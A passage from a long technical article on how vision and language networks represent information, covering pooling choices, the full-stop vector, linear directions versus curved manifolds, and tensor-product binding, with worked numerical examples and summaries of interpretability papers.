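| All positions | 0.88 | 0.82 |

An average can reveal position only because the patch vectors vary with their location in the image. If they didn't, moving an animal across the scene would leave the average unchanged. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves spatial information that the CLS token loses. That would explain the result for the animals, but not why the large figures became harder to locate.

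In the SigLIP experiment described earlier, averaging made it almost impossible to recover the colour and shape of a small target, which seems to conflict with this result. But those scenes were crowded, and the classifier had to name a combination of properties, not a position. Neither experiment supports a general rule about small objects, and trying both vectors takes little effort.

### From trees to vectors for words and sentences

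Linguists traditionally represented a sentence as a tree of words and phrases, and logicians represented it as a formula. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) traces this symbolic tradition back to Pāṇini's theories of language around 500 BCE and Aristotle's logic around 350 BCE. A tree for "a red cube to the left of a blue ball" groups "red" with "cube" and "blue" with "ball", so it shows which color belongs to which object. A vector for the same phrase is just a list of numbers. In the lecture *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, McCoy (2025) called it an apparent paradox that networks built on such vectors do so well with language.

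Word embeddings, which became popular around 2013, give each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Later models such as BERT, from 2018, compute a vector for each token based on its context, so the two uses of "bank" can have different vectors. A transformer computes a new vector for each token at every layer.

Researchers who need a vector for a whole sentence, for instance to search a collection of documents, often use a sentence-embedding model, which is trained to produce one. They evaluate the model on tasks that use its vectors directly. *Layer by Layer*, for example, compared the layers of three models on MTEB, a large collection of such tasks.

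Developers of ordinary language models judge a model by the text it produces. Its internal states matter mainly to researchers who want to know how it works, and they have not settled on a single way to test those states. Many train probes to detect a word's grammatical category or meaning. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that some studies of layers analyse a probe's target, while others analyse a similarity score between two layers, a block of layers or a geometric property such as curvature. Two studies can disagree about which layer matters most because they measured different things.

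### Why researchers read the full stop

In BERT, every token's vector can depend on the whole sentence, so any position could hold a summary. In most current language models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "A red cube is to the left of a blue ball.", the vector at "cube" contains nothing about the ball, because that vector would be the same however the sentence continued. The full stop is the first position whose vector can depend on the whole sentence.

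McCoy and colleagues give this as one reason for treating the vector at the full stop as the model's encoding of the sentence. They add that a model could benefit from one place where such information accumulates. Their other reason is that earlier experiments had found sentence-level information at punctuation marks. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that information about whether a text was positive or negative collected at commas and full stops, which sometimes mattered more to the model's answers than the phrases before them. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that removing commas, articles and other minor tokens lowered scores on tests of knowledge and long-text comprehension, even when they removed only irrelevant tokens.

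McCoy and colleagues tested the idea on seven language models. They took the vector at the full stop from five layers of each model and trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone. A reconstruction counted as correct only if it matched the original word for word.

- For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with 80 possible nouns and 16 verbs, the reconstruction was perfect at every layer tested.
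- For lists of three to five nouns, it was typically right more than 85% of the time.
- For sentences with more varied grammar, it was typically right more than half the time.

The vector at the full stop contains a lot of information about the sentence, including who helped whom. But a six-layer transformer is a powerful decoder, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't show whether the language model uses that information.

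Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested more directly whether models use the vectors at punctuation marks. They fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short passages, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they replaced the vectors at full stops and question marks with zeros to see whether the model needed them. Then they kept those vectors and replaced all the others to see whether the punctuation vectors were enough. They were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

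Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for the full stop than it looks. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the marks separately, the question mark was both necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. It comes at the end of the prompt, so it can draw on everything before it. The full stops were necessary only in the first five layers, and were not sufficient there. Another experiment does suggest that full stops carry some information. The researchers replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another passage, then asked about a fact found only in that passage. When they made the swap at the fifth layer, DeepSeek gave the other passage's answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The same swap had almost no effect on Gemma.

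The vector at the full stop also differs from a purpose-built sentence embedding. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tried to predict both with a formula that combines a vector for each word with one for its role, such as subject or object. The formula's R² was above 0.90 for all three embedding models, but they report only that it was above 0.60 for the three language models. They suggest the difference may arise because the vector at the full stop was not trained to represent the sentence. It serves other purposes, such as helping to predict what comes next.

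### Choosing a layer, a position and a way to pool

The best place to start depends on the question:

| Question | State to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of picture is this? | CLS token or other pooled vector | May lose layout and detail |
| What is in this part of the picture? | Patch vectors in their grid | Hundreds or thousands of vectors per picture |
| What does this word mean here? | Vector at the word's last token | In most language models, leaves out whatever follows the word |
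| What does this sentence say to a language model? | Vector at the full stop | The model may not use it as a summary |
| How similar are these two texts? | Output of an embedding model | Its training determines what counts as similar |

The best layer is often an intermediate one, but this depends on how closely the new task resembles the network's training task. *Perception Encoder*, a paper from Meta, compared three vision models with different kinds of training and found that performance fell less in the layers after its peak when the two tasks were similar. For example, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, was good at spatial tasks, but its performance on questions about images peaked well before the last layer. In one mid-sized version of Meta's own model, roughly the last six layers seemed to be devoted to building the single vector that training compared with captions.

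Trying every layer multiplies the work, and if a researcher tests 24 layers and reports the best, some of its advantage may be luck. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its score on another corrects for this.

A model can also learn how much weight to give each patch, which is called attention pooling. When Meta's researchers added it to *Perception Encoder*, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points and the average over a set of harder tests rose by 0.9. The change also moved the best layer for detecting objects deeper into the network. The best layer in one model may therefore not be the best in another that differs only in how it pools.

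Video can also be pooled over time. *Perception Encoder* turns eight frames of a clip into eight vectors and averages them. This worked surprisingly well for naming actions and matching clips to captions. But the average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a clip of someone opening a door would get the same vector as that clip played backwards. The vector can contain information about order only if there are clues to it within the frames.

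### What transformers and joint training have changed

Vision and language researchers now extract more similar representations than they used to. Since the vision transformer appeared in 2020, both have been able to use an array with one vector per position at each layer. Their training methods have also become more similar. Training a vision network to restore hidden image patches resembles training BERT to restore hidden words.

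Some models learn from images and text together. CLIP, an influential example from 2021, has one encoder for pictures and another for captions. Training moves the vectors of a matching picture and caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Researchers can then classify a picture without training a classifier, by checking which of several written descriptions has the vector closest to the picture's.

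This method needs a single vector from each side, so it raises the pooling problem again. Siméoni and colleagues note that CLIP's focus on the whole image limits how well it connects words with particular regions. To match DINOv3 with text, they joined the CLS token to the average of the patch vectors and trained a text encoder to match the combination. Many language models that accept images avoid pooling and treat the patch vectors as extra tokens.

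Some differences come from the data and remain even when the architecture is shared. The number of patches depends on the size of the image. DINOv3 splits a 256 × 256 pixel picture into 256 patches, and the same picture at 4,096 × 4,096 into 65,536. Its feature maps are still stable at the larger size, but each patch covers a much smaller part of the scene. A sentence has the same words however it is displayed, although different models may split long words differently.

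A complete representation is also easier to define for a sentence than for a picture. McCoy and colleagues could require the exact words in the exact order. Requiring every pixel of a picture would be too strict for most purposes, since a slightly darker photograph shows the same scene, and requiring only the category would be too lenient. Vision researchers have to decide which details in between matter, so they test the same network on classification, segmentation and depth.

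## Vectors: directions, subspaces and curved surfaces

The final vector of a CLS token and the vector at a full stop are both lists of numbers with no obvious parts. Researchers looking for concepts in such vectors usually assume that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a line through the space of possible activations, and that a vector's position along the line shows how strongly the concept is present. This assumption works often enough to be the default, but language models represent days of the week and character counts with more complicated shapes.

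### The linear representation hypothesis

In the simplest version, which Zhang and McCoy write as h = c₁ + … + cₙ, a state is the sum of one vector for each concept in the input. A more specific version gives each concept a strength:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each z is the strength of the corresponding concept. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, add three conditions:

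- There are many more directions than activations in the layer, an arrangement known as superposition.
- Any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is at most some small number ε.
- Only a few of the strengths, at most k, are non-zero for any one state.

The last two conditions make the strengths readable. The dot product of h with a concept's direction gives that concept's strength, plus a small error from every other active concept. If eight concepts are active at strength 1 and ε is 0.05, the error is at most 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, which is small enough to distinguish a strength of 1 from 0.

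A set of directions could satisfy all three conditions without any direction matching a concept that a person would recognise, so *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions as at most necessary, not sufficient. A plain sum also doesn't solve the binding problem, because it doesn't record which object is red.

### A direction from a difference of averages

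The usual way to find a concept's direction is to average the states that have the concept, average those that don't, and subtract. Suppose a layer has two activations and gives these states for four pictures:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | (4, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Ball | (5, 2) | (2, 0) |

The red average is (4.5, 2.5) and the blue average is (1.5, 1), so the direction from blue to red is (3, 1.5). Dividing by its length, 3.35, gives (0.89, 0.45). The dot product of each state with this vector is 4.9 for the red cube, 5.4 for the red ball and 1.8 for both blue objects, so a cut-off of 3.5 sorts the pictures by colour.

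The examples have to be balanced. If the only pictures were the red cube and the blue ball, the difference would be (2, 3), which mixes colour with shape. The blue cube would then score twice as high as the blue ball.

People use "linear" for several different findings about such a table. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three:

1. **Separability:** a flat boundary divides the red states from the blue ones.
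2. **A shared direction:** changing blue to red always moves the state the same way, though the distance may vary.
3. **Additivity:** the change always adds exactly the same vector.

In the table, the change moves the cube's state by (3, 1) and the ball's by (3, 2). The cosine between these two moves is 0.96, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The colours are therefore separable, and the change has nearly the same direction for both objects. Additivity holds a little less closely, because the two moves also differ in length.

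Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision models to see whether the same change in different pictures shifts their embeddings in the same direction. For the change from two to three, they used pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They paired each "two" with a "three" of the same type that had a similar embedding, and compared the directions of the differences. Within a single type of picture, the directions agreed more than chance would predict in every model. Directions calculated from one type and tested on another did better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the figures were 97.8% within a type and 18.3% across types.

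The definition also requires much more than beating chance. In SigLIP, the direction from two fingers to three had an average cosine of 0.86 with the directions between other pairs of finger pictures, but only 0.30 with those between pairs of handwritten digits. In a model trained with category labels, the corresponding direction's match with the digits was indistinguishable from chance. A researcher who finds a direction for "three" using pictures of fingers should therefore test it on other kinds of picture before calling it the model's direction for three.

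### Four claims about shape

A direction is one of several shapes that researchers have proposed, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| One axis per factor | Each activation varies with one property and no other |
| One direction per concept | Changing the concept moves the state along the same line, whatever else is in the input |
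| One subspace per concept | The concept needs several dimensions, which do not split into separate features |
| One curved surface per quantity | The quantity's values lie in order along a curve or surface |

The colour direction in the worked example uses both activations, so it satisfies the second claim but not the first. Weekdays arranged in a ring would satisfy the third and fourth claims but not the second. They would still be linear in one sense, because a ring lies in a plane, which is a flat subspace.

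### Why unlabelled data cannot pick out the axes

Researchers call a representation disentangled if it has a separate axis for each factor that varies in the data. For pictures that vary in size and brightness, one activation would track size and another would track brightness. There is a mathematical obstacle to finding such axes without labels, though many have hoped that networks could do it.

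Suppose size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define two mixtures:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The joint distribution of size and brightness is circular, so rotation leaves it unchanged, and u₁ and u₂ are also independent with the same bell curve. A model that builds pictures from u₁ and u₂ can produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, as one that builds them from size and brightness, so no number of unlabelled pictures could show which pair of axes is right.

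In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that when several independent, continuous factors generate the data, infinitely many other sets of independent variables fit the data equally well but mix all the factors. Recovering the original factors therefore takes labels or further assumptions. For example, if the factors combine linearly and at most one follows a bell curve, independent component analysis can recover them, apart from their order and scale.

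Under the theorem, a network can still happen to have one axis per factor, but fitting unlabelled data well is no evidence that it does. Taking a difference of averages avoids this problem because the researcher has labelled which pictures are red.

### Circles for days and months

A single line suits a property such as brightness, which ranges from dark to bright. It suits weekdays less well, because they repeat in a cycle, and a line would put the first and last days far apart.

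*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and a code with a separate unit for each breed of dog splits in the second. A circle is not reducible. Its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1 however it is rotated, so knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and they are not independent. It also can't be split into parts that are never active together, because a straight line contains at most two of its points.

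The revised hypothesis keeps the sum but replaces each single direction with a small subspace:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and each V is a matrix that maps that list into the full activation space.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features using sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and plotted what each group contributed to the activations. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. These three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are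 rare or their method missed them.

They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right even though it has the circles, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

For Llama and Mistral, the researchers located the circle in the state at the word for the starting day. They moved the state to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. Later layers evidently use the position on the circle to determine which day the question starts from.

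*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic with ordinary numbers rather than by rotating a circle of days or months. For "six months after August", it treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. The answer begins to emerge at the last position in layer 18, but a calendar circle for it becomes reliably detectable there only in layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made the model name a month.

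These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because Engels and colleagues changed the input day and Feucht and colleagues studied the calculation itself. The model also represents the sum on circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers instead of every 7 or 12. Only 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in that part of the layer, carry out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

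The calendar circles may come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns in the table are sine and cosine waves, and using a sine and a cosine as coordinates places the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that this determines the geometry of word embeddings, and their predictions also match large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. A circle in a model's states can therefore reflect a regularity in its training text, whether or not the model uses the circle.

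### Curves for counts and positions

The clearest example of a curve that a model uses involves line breaks. Much of the training text for language models has lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, but it receives text as tokens.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear model could predict the number of characters since the last line break from the state after the first layer, with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the layer 2 states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variation. Accurate linear prediction is therefore not enough to show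 that a 
quantity is represented along a single direction.

Both findings can be true because a corkscrew moves forward along its axis as it winds. A linear model can recover the distance along the axis without capturing the winding, which helps to keep counts distinct. The curve is a compromise between a single dimension, where neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use too many dimensions.

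Attention heads use this shape. The line width has its own curve, and some heads rotate one curve to align it with the other at an offset. The dot product between a point on each curve is then large when the character count is within a certain distance of the line width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace containing the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the state with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* applied the same setup to models with public weights and also found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line.

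Some quantities are represented on a surface instead of a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that a language model's representations of colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as another dimension. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) found that the represented positions of stars and constellations form a sphere.

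### Mixtures of landmarks in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues propose a different structure for vision transformers. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the Base version of DINOv2, with a dictionary of 32,000 vectors and only eight allowed for each token. The autoencoder explained over 88% of the variance, but its dictionary didn't fit the linear hypothesis well. Some vectors were much more similar to each other than the hypothesis allows, while others were near opposites, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Three vectors that indicated position in the picture were active throughout the dataset, although under the hypothesis, each concept should be active only occasionally.

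Their alternative is the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It replaces directions with archetypes, which are particular points in activation space, and sorts the archetypes into groups. A group for animals might contain a rabbit, a fox and a cat, while another might contain colours. Each state uses a few groups, and takes a weighted average of the archetypes in each:

h = Σ over active groups ( w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ), with all w ≥ 0 and the weights in each group summing to 1

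The possible weighted averages of a group's archetypes fill a convex shape, such as a triangle if there are three archetypes. A straight line between any two points in a convex shape stays inside it. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum.

Attention produces this structure almost automatically. Because softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, each head's output is a weighted average of its value vectors. Suppose one head has the values (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Its output lies in the triangle they form, and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give (1, 1). A second head with the values (1, 0) and (1, 2) can produce any point on the line between them, and equal weights also give (1, 1). The layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix, which turns a convex shape into another convex shape, and adds the results. If both matrices leave the vectors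 unchanged, these two outputs add up to (2, 2), and the possible sums fill a four-sided shape with corners at (1, 0), (5, 0), (5, 2) and (1, 6).

This derivation covers only the output of attention, though. The remaining steps in a transformer layer don't have to preserve the structure. The value vectors also change from picture to picture, whereas the hypothesis assumes a fixed set of archetypes.

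The formula is still a sum of vectors, but its weights are more restricted than the strengths in the linear hypothesis. Within a group of animals, increasing the weight on "rabbit" must reduce the weight on the others, and no weight can exceed 100%. Under the linear hypothesis, a concept can grow stronger without limit and without weakening any other.

Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence from ImageNet pictures, and describe them as compatible with the hypothesis, not proof of it:

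- **Paths between tokens:** A straight line between two tokens quickly moved away from the states DINOv2 produces, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. The second result is nearly guaranteed, since that path consists of steps between real states. The first is an awkward fit, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex. Straight lines can leave it only if different tokens use different groups.
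- **Few archetypes:** Weighted averages of about ten archetypes per picture reconstructed the tokens at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did. But those ten can be chosen to suit the picture, while the autoencoder had to use the same dictionary for every picture.
- **Groups:** Archetypes tended to be active together in clusters, as the hypothesis predicts. Other structures could produce clusters too.

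Even if the hypothesis is right, the states of one layer are generally not enough to recover the groups. For instance, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles but also the sum of three line segments. As with disentanglement, the solution is to use more information. Fel and colleagues suggest the attention weights and the states of earlier layers, which record how the network built the sum.

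### Moving between two states

The proposed shapes imply different things about what lies between two states. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day, whereas the midpoint of the shorter arc lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

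Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted smooth curves through the average states for weekdays, months, letters and ages at layer 28, near the output. They then moved the state along either the curve or a straight line while the model answered questions. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the values in order. Along the straight line, probability tended to jump between values that weren't neighbours. The researchers also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it normally produces, where lower is better:

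| | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They found the same contrast in a small network trained to predict video of a car in a valley. Along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up the hill, while along the straight line it became blurred and then jumped to its destination.

But a smooth curve through seven averages doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and also in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. When they moved the state around the ring at layer 2, with most of the network still to run, the output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Moving it at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The smoothness that Wurgaft and colleagues observed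 may therefore come from intervening so close to the output.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose states lie between two days. They tried time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the state slightly towards Sunday. They found this shift too, but clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it the same distance along a separate early–late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

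When a prompt left it uncertain which of two days was meant, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it, so these prompts didn't fill the gaps between days either. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the states formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

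The evidence favours representing weekdays as seven separate points, with time of day along a separate direction. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a natural state. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous property such as colour could be represented differently.

### Telling the shapes apart

A few checks can narrow down the shape before any intervention:

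1. Average the states for several values of the property, across varied contexts. Two values are not enough, because any two points lie on a line.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the averages vary most. If one component accounts for nearly all the variation and puts the values in order, a single direction may be enough.
3. Compare the straight-line distance between the first and last values with the sum of the steps between neighbours. The two are equal on a line, but on a curve the straight-line distance is shorter.
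4. Calculate the direction in one context and test it in another.
5. Find inputs with intermediate values and check whether their states fall in the gaps.

Running the model on interpolated states then gives a further test, preferably at an early layer as well as a late one:

| Shape | Halfway from A to B | Continuing past B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Intermediate strength | The concept keeps getting stronger |
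| Flat subspace | Intermediate value of each coordinate | The coordinates keep changing at the same rate |
| Curve or curved surface | Intermediate value along the curve; the straight midpoint may be unnatural | The value changes only if the path follows the curve |
| Separate points | No natural state; the output switches abruptly | No further value unless the path reaches another point |
| Minkowski sum | A mixture, if A and B use the same groups | The effect peaks at an archetype, then weakens |

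The last column helps distinguish archetypes from directions. When researchers push a state further along a direction, the effect often levels off or reverses. Fel and colleagues suggest this could be because the state has passed an archetype, but a curve would produce the same pattern, since a straight push eventually leaves it. Researchers can test between these explanations by moving the state towards a proposed archetype from several starting points and checking whether the effect peaks in the same place each time.

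## Tensors: feature maps and role-filler bindings

"Tensor" has two meanings in work on neural networks. Programmers use it for any array of numbers arranged along axes, such as the array a convolutional layer computes from a picture. Researchers who study structure also use it for the result of a tensor product, which multiplies two vectors to record that they belong together. Both kinds of tensor help keep track of which property goes with which object, a problem that sums of directions leave unsolved.

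### Feature maps

A convolutional feature map has three axes: channel, height and width. An early layer might produce a 64 × 56 × 56 map, or 200,704 numbers. Height and width give a location in the picture, and the channel identifies the filter that produced the number.

The next layer relies on these meanings. For output channel k at row i and column j, it computes

y[k, i, j] = Σ w[k, c, a, b] · x[c, i + a, j + b]

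and then applies its non-linear function. The sum runs over the input channels c and the small offsets a and b, which are −1, 0 and 1 for a 3 × 3 filter. The weights don't depend on i or j, so the layer applies the same filter everywhere. With 64 output channels it needs 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output numbers would need about 40 billion, and would have to learn to detect a cube separately in each part of the picture.

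Unlike neighbouring rows or columns, neighbouring channels have no special relationship. An engineer could swap two channels, along with the weights applied to them, without changing the output. Swapping two rows of the map would change the output, because each filter combines adjacent rows. The spatial grid is therefore part of the network's format in Mallory's sense, unlike the grid into which an analyst arranges a vision transformer's patch vectors.

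A feature map can also record which colour belongs to which shape. Suppose a map has four channels and only two locations, left and right:

| Channel | Red cube left of blue ball | Blue cube left of red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Blue | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cube | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ball | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In the first picture, "red" and "cube" are active at the same location, which is enough for a later filter to detect a red cube. If a layer sums each channel over the two locations, every total is 1 for both pictures, so the totals can't distinguish them.

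### The binding problem

A single vector for a whole picture or sentence has no spatial axes, so it can't separate its contents by location. If the vector is a plain sum of one vector per concept, a red cube and a blue ball give the same vector as a blue cube and a red ball. In examples from McCoy and colleagues, "cats chase dogs" would likewise have the same vector as "dogs chase cats", and 4 − 7 the same vector as 7 − 4. Networks can distinguish such inputs, so their states must contain more than a plain sum of the parts.

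One possible solution is to give each combination, such as "red cube" or "cats as subject", its own vector. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, but 50,000 words and 20 grammatical positions would require a million vectors. The vectors could also be unrelated, in which case a network that had learned about cats as subjects would have to learn about cats as objects from scratch.

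### Binding with a tensor product

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed building each combination from two reusable vectors, one for the filler and one for its role. He doubted that the learning methods of the time could produce such representations, but suggested that this kind of analysis would be needed to explain how networks represent language if they ever learned to do so.

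For the cube and the ball, the fillers can be the two colours and the roles the two objects that have them:

- Fillers: red = (1, 2) and blue = (2, −1)
- Roles: cube = (1, 1) and ball = (1, −1)

The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the first by every number in the second. For ordinary vectors it is also called the outer product, and the result is a matrix. Red ⊗ cube has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). A tensor product representation adds up the matrices for all the filler-role pairs:

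| | Red cube, blue ball | Blue cube, red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Colour ⊗ cube | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (2, 2), (−1, −1) |
| Colour ⊗ ball | (2, −2), (−1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) |
| Sum of the two matrices | (3, −1), (1, 3) | (3, 1), (1, −3) |
| Plain sum of the colours | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The plain sums are identical, but the matrices are not.

To recover the colour of the cube, a later layer needs a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the cube's role and 0 with the ball's. The dot products of u = (½, ½) with the rows of the first matrix are (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) is red. For the ball, u = (½, −½) gives (2, −1), which is blue. This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and can still be accurate when that condition fails. If both roles had the same vector, the matrix would be (red + blue) ⊗ role for both pictures, and a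 later layer could not recover which object was which colour.

A feature map fits the same scheme. If the role vectors are (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, the tensor product puts each location's features in a separate column. Tensor product representations generalise this by allowing roles that aren't places, such as "subject", and role vectors that overlap. They can also bind more than two vectors. For example, colour ⊗ shape ⊗ place would produce an array with three axes that also records that the cube is on the left.

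Networks store vectors, not matrices, and they may stretch or rotate the numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore use the form

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where W is a matrix that turns the flattened sum into a vector of the right length and b is a constant vector. The individual numbers in h may then show no pattern at all. A later layer can still unbind the colours, because it can undo W with another matrix, provided that W has kept the relevant information.

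### Fitting the equation to a network

DISCOVER, the method McCoy and colleagues use, tests whether a trained network's states follow this equation:

1. Choose the state to explain, such as the vector from which a network produces its output.
2. Decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
3. Keep the network fixed and learn filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that minimise the squared difference between the equation's output and the real state.
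4. On new inputs, replace the real state with the equation's output, run the rest of the network, and count how often the whole answer is correct.

The fourth step is an intervention, and it matters because an approximation can be numerically close while missing the detail the network needs.

Their main example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. They trained ten copies, all of which got every test list right. They then tried five ways of assigning roles, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

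| Roles | Q | M | Z | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Poor |
| Position from the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | Almost as good as both positions |
| Both positions | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 2nd | 4th and 1st | At least 99.98% correct in every copy |
| Neighbouring letters | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | Worse than both positions |
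| The same role for all | – | – | – | – | Poor |

The failures show that the equation can't fit just anything. If roles are positions from the left, for example, the state for Q M Z, minus the state for Q S, plus the state for V S, must equal the state for V M Z. The number of adjustable parameters alone doesn't explain the results either, since the neighbouring-letter scheme has 729 roles and did worse than the scheme using both positions, which has 21.

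McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on four kinds of network, including transformers, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists. With both positions as the role, average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of network and task, and above 99% in the rest. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant. Giving every letter the same role worked fairly well for these networks, so networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it.

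### Language models

McCoy and colleagues approximated the vector at the full stop in seven language models and gave the approximations to the decoders described earlier, which they had trained to reconstruct the preceding text. For simple sentences, approximations using the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect reconstructions. For lists of nouns, approximations using 12 roles based on position did nearly as well as the real vectors, while those using 301 roles based on the preceding word did much worse. Position also did better than grammatical role for sentences with more varied grammar, even when they trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis.

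For these varied sentences, the decoders often did better with the approximations than with the real vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow the equation only roughly, and that DISCOVER produces cleaner versions of them. That is plausible, since the decoders were trained only on real vectors. But the equation receives the correct words and positions as input, so its score doesn't measure how much of the sentence the model's own vector preserves.

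Those decoders weren't part of the language models, so the researchers ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS itself. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, logical deduction, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for the first token that varied between prompts and every token after it, then let the model answer using the replacements.

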